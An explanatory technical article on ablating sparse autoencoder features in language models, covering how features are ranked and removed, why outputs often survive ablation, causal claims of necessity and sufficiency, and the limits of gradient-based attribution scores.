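# Ablating Top-Attributed Sparse Autoencoder Features in Language Models: What the Test Shows and Why Outputs Often Do Not Change

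## Background: how features are found, ranked and removed

In feature ablation, a researcher identifies components inside a language model that seem to produce a given output, switches them off, and runs the model again to see whether the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking down its computation. It uses the same reasoning as lesion studies in neuroscience, which is that if a part produces a behaviour, damaging that part should impair the behaviour. Since about 2023, the components have often been features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that represents the model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned directions.

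### Inside a transformer

Transformer language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream.

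Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers both add to the residual stream. An attention head, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, carries information between positions by reading the stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position independently. Whatever a component writes remains available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative.

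After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a single logit means little on its own. Researchers therefore tend to report the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

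Several of the experiments below use the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model has to continue a sentence like "After Mary and John arrived at the office, John handed a letter to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, so IOI is one of the few tasks where researchers can check new methods against a fairly detailed account of the mechanism. Across 100,000 such sentences, they measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, or odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability was only 49%, because much of the rest falls on words that are neither name.

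### Why not simply switch off neurons?

Researchers could switch off individual neurons, the coordinates of an MLP layer's activity, but they have mostly found neurons hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Switching off such a "polysemantic" neuron, one with several unrelated meanings, would disturb all of them at once. The difficulty is more basic in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean anything.

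A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, including one trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them despite some interference, since features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. If large models do the same, the meaningful units are directions in the activation space, and these directions have to be found.

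Some direct evidence also suggests that such directions make better units than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the components behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Fewer than 100 nodes, counting both SAE features and terms for what the SAEs miss, accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors the features, as the paper acknowledges, because each of those leftover terms is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Some researchers still work with neurons, judging by the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

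### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$ from the model, say the residual stream after layer 9 at one token, and processes it in two stages. The encoder computes an activation $a_i$ for every feature in the dictionary:

$$a = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The decoder then adds up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

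$$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i d_i + b$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are constant vectors (biases), and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the activations to zero. During training the SAE adjusts all of these to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while using few features at a time. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Since the reconstruction is never perfect, the full accounting has one more term:

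$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the features do not reproduce.

SAEs differ mainly in the choice of $\sigma$. Suppose the encoder has computed raw values of 0.2, 1.5 and 3.0 for some three features.

- ReLU, the earliest choice, zeroes negative values and keeps the rest, so all three survive. Training adds a penalty on the total size of the activations to keep their number down, and a side effect of that penalty is that it shrinks the activations that remain.
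- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others. With $k = 1$ only the 3.0 survives. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it because it fixes the number of active features directly and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, gives every feature its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it and passes the rest through unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5, the 1.5 and the 3.0 survive at full strength.

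Most researchers use dictionaries that somebody else has trained. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, list the particulars of three public families, which recur in this literature:

| SAE family | Language model | Length of vector | Features per layer | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 small | 768 | about 32,000 | TopK, $k = 32$ |
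| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | about 16,000 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | about 32,000 | TopK in training, then JumpReLU |

Much larger ones exist. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Let the residual stream have only two dimensions and the dictionary three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the bias be $(0.1, 0.1)$. The model produces the activation vector $x = (2.8, 0.8)$, and the encoder returns the activations 2, 0 and 1. The reconstruction is then

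$$2\,(1, 0) + 0\,(0, 1) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.1) = (2.7, 0.9)$$

and the error is $(2.8, 0.8) - (2.7, 0.9) = (0.1, -0.1)$. To ablate the third feature, a researcher sets its activation from 1 to 0 and leaves everything else alone, error included. The edited vector is $(2.2, 0.0)$, and the remaining layers of the model run on that instead of on $(2.8, 0.8)$. One gets the same result by subtracting $1 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ from the original vector, which is how Liu and colleagues write the operation.

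Leaving out an SAE's reconstruction error can make the model noticeably worse, even when the error is small. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error made up between 1% and 15% of the variance of the activations. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only the reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A researcher who swapped in the reconstruction and deleted a feature in the same run could not tell how much of the damage came from each change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to compute the error once on the original input and hold it fixed, so that the model with the SAE spliced in gives exactly its normal outputs until somebody edits a feature.

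Early results suggested that removing a feature has the expected effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that fires on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the logit of "s", the token expected after an apostrophe in a possessive or in "let's".

### Rank, remove, compare

For a whole task, as opposed to one apostrophe, researchers cannot guess in advance which features to remove, and there are too many to try them all. On Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counts between 10,700 and 31,100 candidate features for each example. So the test usually runs in this order:

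1. Choose a measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and give each feature an attribution score, a cheap estimate (usually from gradients) of how much the feature contributes to that measure. Sort the features by score.
2. Ablate the features at the top of the list, by setting their activations to zero or to some reference value, and run the rest of the model from the edited vector.
3. Compare the output with that of the unedited model.

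*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) takes the 100 features with the highest attribution on a task, such as indirect object identification (IOI), zeroes each one and measures how much the model's whole next-token distribution changes. Ablation also requires choosing token positions, which is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper's IOI test removed features only at the position where the model gives its answer. IOI features act mostly at the names, so 98 of the top 100 were never active at the answer position, and zeroing them there had no effect. The corrected version ablates each feature at every task-relevant position where it is active.

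The comparison in the third step usually includes a run with randomly chosen features removed, because removing any set of features disturbs the model a little. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) runs every sentence once with no edit, once without the chosen features and once without an equally large random set. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also compares two ways of ranking features. It ablates the features to which the output is most sensitive, as measured by gradient, the features that best match a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations), and an equal number of random features.

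One would expect the model to fail once the features at the top of the list are gone. Often it does not. The clearest numbers come from Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, who trained an SAE with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9, at the last position of IOI prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts the SAE had at least one feature that fired strongly when that name was the right answer and weakly or not at all when it was the wrong one. By the look of them, these were the features that held the answer. Munigety removed more and more of them together:

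| Features removed | Mean logit difference | Prompts with the right name ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Removing fifteen features lowered the odds for the right name from about 41 to 1 to about 28 to 1, but the model still got nearly every prompt right. Munigety ranked the features by how selectively they fired, not by a gradient-based score, so this procedure is similar to the one above but not the same. Removing a single feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average on prompts where that feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on the others.

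A much larger survey found similarly mixed results. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.9 million features across six models and three SAE families, focusing on those that fire on a single vocabulary item. Deleting one of these features lowered its token's logit in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer tested, so the features do contribute. Yet with the Llama Scope SAEs, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original predicted rank in 96% to 98% of cases (a token that had ranked third would end up sixth or better). Very large ablations can also leave much of a model's performance intact. Liu and colleagues removed 2,529 features from Gemma-2-2B, chosen because their activity rose with how story-like a text was. Before the ablation, the model chose the right ending for an English story 82.7%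 of the time. Its accuracy dropped by only 9.1 percentage points more than it did when they removed the same number of random features.

The result is common but not universal. Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement by ablating only a few nodes of the circuits they had found, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine features tied to in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt) cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The nine in-context learning features, like Munigety's fifteen, came from the residual stream at the final position of the prompt.

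## From an ablation to a causal claim: necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Removing Munigety's fifteen name features from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference, but the model still got nearly every prompt right. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the features help the model pick the right name, and refutes the claim that the model cannot do so without them. Both claims are causal, but they need different evidence.

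### Four causal claims

A feature is *necessary* for an output if removing it stops the model from producing that output. It makes a *partial contribution* if removing it weakens the output, whether or not the answer changes. It is *sufficient* if adding it, at a strength it reaches on ordinary text, produces the output on a prompt where the model would not otherwise give it. Its effect is *specific* if removing it harms this output more than it harms others, and more than removing a comparable feature would.

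| Claim | Experiment | Result the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the feature where it is active | The model no longer gives the output |
| Partial contribution | Ablate the feature and use a graded measure, such as the logit difference | The measure drops, though the answer may stay the same |
| Sufficiency | Copy the feature's value into a prompt that lacks it | The output appears |
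| Specificity | Ablate the feature, then comparable features chosen at random, and record other outputs too | The chosen feature causes a clearly larger drop, mostly in the one output |

Necessity and sufficiency need separate tests because neither implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these tests noising and denoising. In noising, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and overwrites some activations with ones saved from a corrupted prompt. If the behaviour breaks, those activations were necessary to maintain it. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and pastes in activations from the normal one. If the behaviour comes back, those activations were sufficient to restore it.

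Their example is an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so each is necessary. When the input is random words instead, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron alone does. A component late in the computation can pass the sufficiency test simply because its value already reflects everything upstream.

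All four claims also depend on the prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning, says that ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution" and steering suggests sufficiency "in a context". The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that deal with who the leader is, but not those that make the answer a country, since both prompts need those equally.

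### Two features, three ways to combine them

Necessity and sufficiency come apart as soon as two features feed the same later component. Suppose features A and B are each either active (1) or inactive (0), and a component C reads both. The logit difference between the right and the wrong answer is $4C - 1$, so the model is right when C is fully active and wrong when C is off. C might combine its inputs in any of three ways:

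| How C combines A and B | Both active | Only one active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: C = 1 if at least one is active | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| AND: C = 1 only if both are active | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum: C = (A + B) / 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Reading a row from left to right gives the results of ablation, and reading it from right to left gives the results of putting features in. Under OR, ablating A or B alone has no effect, but ablating both makes the answer wrong, so each feature is sufficient and neither is necessary. Under AND, ablating either one makes the answer wrong, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Under the sum, each feature changes the logit difference by 2 units, whether it is ablated or put in. A researcher who only checked whether the answer was right could not tell the sum from OR, because ablating one feature under the sum leaves a logit difference of 1, which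 still gives the right answer.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using connections between attention heads and MLP layers rather than SAE features. They labelled a connection OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising found it, and ADDER (their name for the sum) if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output distribution. Removing one AND connection changed the output about as much as removing two, removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections changed the output much more than removing one. The OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, and the AND connections usually came from components with different functions.

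How often the pure OR case occurs is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that ADDER groups contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, had expected that several causes of the same effect in a neural network would usually add up, so that removing any one of them would have a measurable effect. When writing the paper, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components were active together and each could produce the full effect alone.

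Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. In an example from Ned Hall that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. It would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown. Under a simple counterfactual test, C causes E only if E would not have happened without C, so neither throw caused the bottle to shatter, which can't be right. David Lewis, who gave the counterfactual theory its modern form, treated this kind of dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation.

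In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. The counterpart in a language model is a backup component that takes over only after an ablation. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) lists factors that are neither individually necessary nor sufficient, as in the sum, among the main difficulties in finding the causes of a complex event. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it is not.

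### Steering is a weak test of sufficiency

Steering injects a feature, so it looks like the test of sufficiency that Mueller recommends, but researchers often steer with values the feature never takes on ordinary text. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examines a published example, a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires more on names the model knows nothing about. Adding a large multiple of the feature's direction raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unknown entities from 33.0% to 79.0%, which seems to show that the feature produces the refusals.

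They then set the feature to chosen values at only the last token of the entity's name. Setting it to the 95th percentile of its ordinary values changed the rate of declining by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, which is higher than any they had seen without an edit, changed the rate by 12.0 points. The model reacts to the feature's direction, but mostly at strengths that do not occur in normal use. An edit that large may work through later computations that ordinary variation in the feature does not affect.

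To measure sufficiency at ordinary values, Che and Li take pairs of prompts, such as a question about an unknown film and a matching question about a known one. Let $b_1$ be the average strength of the behaviour on the prompts that show it, and $b_0$ its average on their partners. Copying the feature's value from each prompt of the first kind into its partner changes $b_0$ to $b_0'$, and copying in the opposite direction changes $b_1$ to $b_1'$. Then

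$$\text{installation} = \frac{b_0' - b_0}{b_1 - b_0}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{b_1 - b_1'}{b_1 - b_0}$$

Installation measures the share of the difference that appears when one copies the feature's value in, and removal measures the share that disappears when one overwrites it with the other value. An installation score of 1 means that the feature alone is enough to produce the whole difference. A third test, rescue, is for cases where a backup might mask the effect of removal. One damages the behaviour by editing an earlier layer, restores only the feature, and measures how much of the damage this undoes.

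| Tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject-verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known-versus-unknown direction, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known-versus-unknown direction, Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma-2-2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

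Each of the two "directions" is the difference between the model's average activation on known entities and its average on unknown ones, rather than an SAE feature. Llama's direction behaves much like a feature in the OR row of the toy example, since adding it produces nearly the whole behaviour and removing it has little effect. Gemma's is closer to the AND row. Che and Li warn that the removal figure for Llama may be too low, because they edited only one token at one layer and later layers could be making up for the loss.

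The two single features did poorly on both tests, and none of their four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. The known-entity feature also failed another test. Asking about entities by their common names instead of rare ones (for example, the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F") raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire residual stream vector at that token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised it by 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points, so the relevant information was at that token and layer, but this feature did not carry it.

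### Specific compared with what?

A drop after ablation is evidence about the chosen features only if comparable ablations cause a smaller drop. Researchers can check this with a matched random control, in which they ablate the same number of other features, chosen at random from those that fire about as often and as strongly.

The matching matters because most SAE features are inactive at any given token. In OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, a feature chosen at random has roughly a one in a thousand chance of being active at a given token, so ablating it would usually change nothing. Nearly any active feature would seem important compared with such a control.

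A second comparison is between outputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a score for this comparison, "ablation specificity", which applies when researchers know the true features in advance. They take inputs where only one true feature is active, zero the matching SAE feature, and divide the drop in the target feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. If the target drops by 0.5 and the others change by 0.05 on average, the ratio is 10. A ratio near 1 means the ablation changed the target about as much as it changed the others on average.

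Ablating a feature can have a specific effect even if the feature is not necessary for the model's answer. In Munigety's single-feature ablations, almost all the effects were on prompts where the ablated feature's name was the answer, but the model rarely changed its answer.

### What "no change, so no cause" assumes

When ablating a feature leaves the output unchanged, we can conclude that the feature is not a cause of that output only if several other things are true.

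1. **The score predicted this intervention.** An attribution score estimates the effect of one particular edit, such as swapping a feature's value for its value on another prompt. If the estimate is poor, or the researcher then makes a different edit, the features at the top of the list may be the wrong ones.
2. **The edit removed the feature's contribution.** Zeroing a feature at a token where it was not active removes nothing, which was the flaw in the IOI test that edited only the answer position.
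3. **Nothing else carried the information.** Under OR, the second feature is enough without the first.
4. **Later layers did not offset the loss.** Components downstream may write something different once the signal is gone.
5. **The measure could show an effect.** In the sum example, the logit difference falls from 3 to 1 while accuracy stays at 100%.
6. **The feature is a real unit of the model.** The SAE may have divided one of the model's own variables among several features, or learned a direction that the model does not use as a unit.

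If any of these premises is false, the feature may still be a cause. The sections below cover them in order.

Researchers seldom state such premises. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list similar ones for several interpretability methods, including that an ablation removes all of the targeted content and that the behavioural measure reflects the property of interest. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them in part. They chose the ten deliberately, so the count does not show how common such sections are in the field. Their larger sample of thirty papers adds little on this point, since the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers state exactly which quantity they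 want to estimate and which interventions the claim covers.

A positive result relies on fewer of these premises. Backups and compensation in later layers tend to shrink the effect of an ablation, so a drop much larger than the one from ablating matched controls is evidence that the ablated features contribute, even if nobody has checked for backups or compensation.

### Successful ablations

Marks and colleagues provide one of the clearest successes, in their work on subject-verb agreement. They begin with pairs of prompts that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each feature they want the indirect effect, which is how much the output measure $m$ changes when the model runs on the first prompt with the feature's activation $a$ set to its value on the second:

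$$\text{IE} = m\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\right) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m$ could be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They estimate the effects from gradients, average them over many pairs, and keep every feature whose estimate exceeds a threshold in magnitude. They also treat each SAE's reconstruction error as a node with its own score, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in the model during an ablation unless they remove it. They call the nodes they keep, and the connections between them, a sparse feature circuit.

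The circuits for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the teacher sees") make sense to a human reader in both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Some features detect whether the main noun is singular or plural, and others detect where the clause begins and ends. Information about the noun's number moves to the end of the clause, and features near the output then promote the matching verb form.

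Marks and colleagues test a circuit in both directions. First they set everything outside it to its average value and ask how much of the task survives. They call this faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ that of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of a model with every node averaged out. In Gemma-2-2B, 500 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 50,000 neurons to account for half. Then they remove the circuit and keep the rest, which tests whether the circuit is necessary as a group. This is the test, mentioned earlier, in which losing a few nodes eliminated the task performance. It took hundreds of neurons to do the same in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

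Ablating a group of features deals with the OR problem to the extent that the group includes all the alternatives. Che and Li later tested 147 of the Pythia agreement features (the top row of the table above) on nouns that had played no part in choosing them. These features account for about 95% of the difference between singular and plural prompts in both directions. As a group, they are close to both sufficient and necessary, on nouns as well as verbs that a researcher can check by hand.

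Marks and colleagues also put ablation to practical use in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could do well by detecting gender, and it largely did. They found the circuit behind its decisions, inspected each feature, and zeroed those that looked irrelevant to the task (55 of 67 in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B). The percentages below come from biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, where the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time.

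| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

The ablation removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender while its accuracy on profession rose, so the effect was specific to the unwanted signal. Retraining did not bring the bias back, and the retrained classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data. Choosing features by the researchers' interpretation also worked about as well as choosing them by measured effect. When the researchers instead removed the 55 Pythia features with the largest measured effect on gender accuracy, profession accuracy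 was again 88.5% and gender accuracy was 54.3%.

The random ablations in this experiment are a weak control. Marks and colleagues say they ablated as many random features as chosen ones, but they don't mention matching the two sets on how often or how strongly the features fired, and many of the random features may have been inactive. The better evidence for specificity is that gender and profession moved in opposite directions.

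Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues used stricter controls in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They applied three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, to Gemma-2-2B's residual stream after layer 12, and used four tasks that the model must learn from its prompt. In the copying task, a random sequence of words recurs and the model must give the word that followed it the first time. In the labelling task, certain trigger words determine the answer. The rule task uses invented words ("Every storpist is a stopin"). In the translation task, the model translates single words.

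They did not rank features by attribution. They selected any feature that was active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's prompts, and consistently so across different prompt templates. That left between 4 and 78 features per task and SAE. They zeroed each set together at the final position, added the reconstruction error back, and compared the result with 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly they fired. The model had answered every test prompt correctly beforehand, so accuracy started at 100%. Each cell gives the accuracy after removing the selected features, then the average after removing a matched random set:

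| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Labelling | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Invented rules | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Translation | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations, by 4.3 to 82.1 points, and always by more than under the random controls. The labelling result with the TopK SAE, the nine-feature ablation mentioned earlier, is about as strong as evidence from an ablation gets. The evidence is much weaker for the ReLU features for copying, since removing them lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points more than removing random ones. The choice of SAE made a large difference on every task, even though the model and the prompts were the same. The researchers also note that, because they removed each set as a whole, the results do not show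 that any single feature in it was necessary.

Hoang and colleagues then tested whether a feature has the same effect on different prompts. They removed each feature alone on up to 64 prompts where it was active and compared the resulting changes in the logits across the model's whole vocabulary. Of the 239 features they had selected for the four tasks, only three shifted the logits in one consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of 74 features scattered widely, and the other 159 features fitted none of the defined patterns. Features selected for a factual task, naming the country a city is in, more often had effects with some structure, but few of these features had a single consistent direction either (14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and a smaller share in the other two SAEs).

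They suggest that the scatter arises because a feature that helps the model copy a word has to raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on the next. Its role can stay the same while its effect on any given token changes. Such a feature would fail a test of the claim that it promotes "apple", and steering with it would have unpredictable results, yet removing it along with a few others can make the model much worse at the task. For these features, the claim to test is that they support copying, and the test has to measure the effect on whichever word is correct for each prompt.

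## What an attribution score predicts

When ablating the top features leaves the answer unchanged, the first thing to check is how the features were ranked. Papers use "top features" for at least three different rankings. One ranks features by association, meaning how closely a feature's activation follows the answer or a concept across many prompts, using a measure such as a correlation or the feature's weight in a probe. Another ranks them by gradient, the rate at which the output measure would change if the feature's activation changed slightly. The third uses attribution scores in the stricter sense, which multiply the gradient by the change in activation that the ablation would make.

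These can disagree completely. Suppose that, on some prompt, the logit difference depends on three features in a straight-line way:

| Feature | Correlation with the answer across prompts | Activation on this prompt | Gradient | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A ranks first by correlation, B by gradient, and C by the product. Ablating A would lower the logit difference by 0.4, and ablating C would lower it by 3. Ablating B would not change it, because B is already at zero.

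### The gradient as an estimate of an ablation

Let $m(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one feature's activation $a$, with the later layers recomputed for each value. An ablation changes $a$ to some reference value $r$, often zero. If $m$ were a straight line, its slope at $a$ would tell us its value at $r$:

$$m(r) \approx m(a) + (r - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The estimated loss from the ablation is therefore

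$$m(a) - m(r) \approx (a - r)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

which for $r = 0$ is just the activation times the gradient. Researchers call this estimate attribution patching.

The attribution score is popular because it takes little compute. Raising feature $i$ by one unit moves the activation vector $x$ by the decoder direction $d_i$, so the feature's gradient is the dot product $d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$. The vector $\nabla_x m$ is the same for every feature, and one backward pass computes it. Measuring the effects exactly takes a separate intervention for every component on every prompt (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026). For Gemma-2-2B, that would mean over 10,000 runs per prompt instead of one forward and one backward pass.

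The reference value matters as much as the gradient. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on one prompt and 4 on a contrasting prompt, and its gradient is 1. The estimated drop in the output metric is 1 if the researcher swaps in the value from the other prompt and 5 if they zero the feature.

### Saturation, thresholds and integrated gradients

The estimate goes wrong when the output does not respond to the feature in a straight line. Two simple cases, both with an activation of 5, show how:

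| | Saturation: $m = \min(a, 2)$ | Threshold: $m = \max(a - 4, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value at $a = 5$ | 2 | 1 |
| Value at $a = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Actual loss from zeroing | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient at $a = 5$ | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution score | 0 | 5 |

In the saturated case, the output stops changing once the activation passes 2, so a small change at 5 has no effect and the score is 0. In the threshold case, the output changes with the activation at 5 but not below 4, so the score wrongly applies the slope at 5 to the flat range below 4. Ablating the feature with the higher score changes the output half as much as ablating the other.

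Saturation gives a feature that matters a low score, so a researcher who ablates only the top-ranked features never tests it. A threshold can explain why removing a highly ranked feature changes the output so little, because it places a feature near the top that matters much less than its score suggests.

Integrated gradients fix both cases by averaging the gradient over the whole path from $r$ to $a$, instead of taking it at one end:

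$$\text{IG} = (a - r)\int_0^1 m'\big(r + t(a - r)\big)\,dt = m(a) - m(r)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the saturated case, the gradient is 1 for two fifths of the path, so the score is $5 \times 2/5 = 2$. In the threshold case, it is 1 for one fifth of the path, so the score is $5 \times 1/5 = 1$. In practice, researchers sample the gradient at a limited number of points. Here, five points are enough to give the exact scores. At activations of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 in the saturated case and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 in the threshold case.

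The formula equals the ablation effect by definition, so a close match between the two is little evidence about the model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes this point about its own comparison of the predicted and measured effects of replacing components with their averages. With 32 sample points, only the error from using a finite number of steps could lower the agreement.

The guarantee also depends on moving one feature at a time, and using a separate path for each feature gives up the savings in compute. Moving all the features together along a single path takes less compute, but guarantees only that the scores sum to the total change. Suppose $m = ab$, with both features at 1. Zeroing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, but each gets a score of only 1/2 along the joint path.

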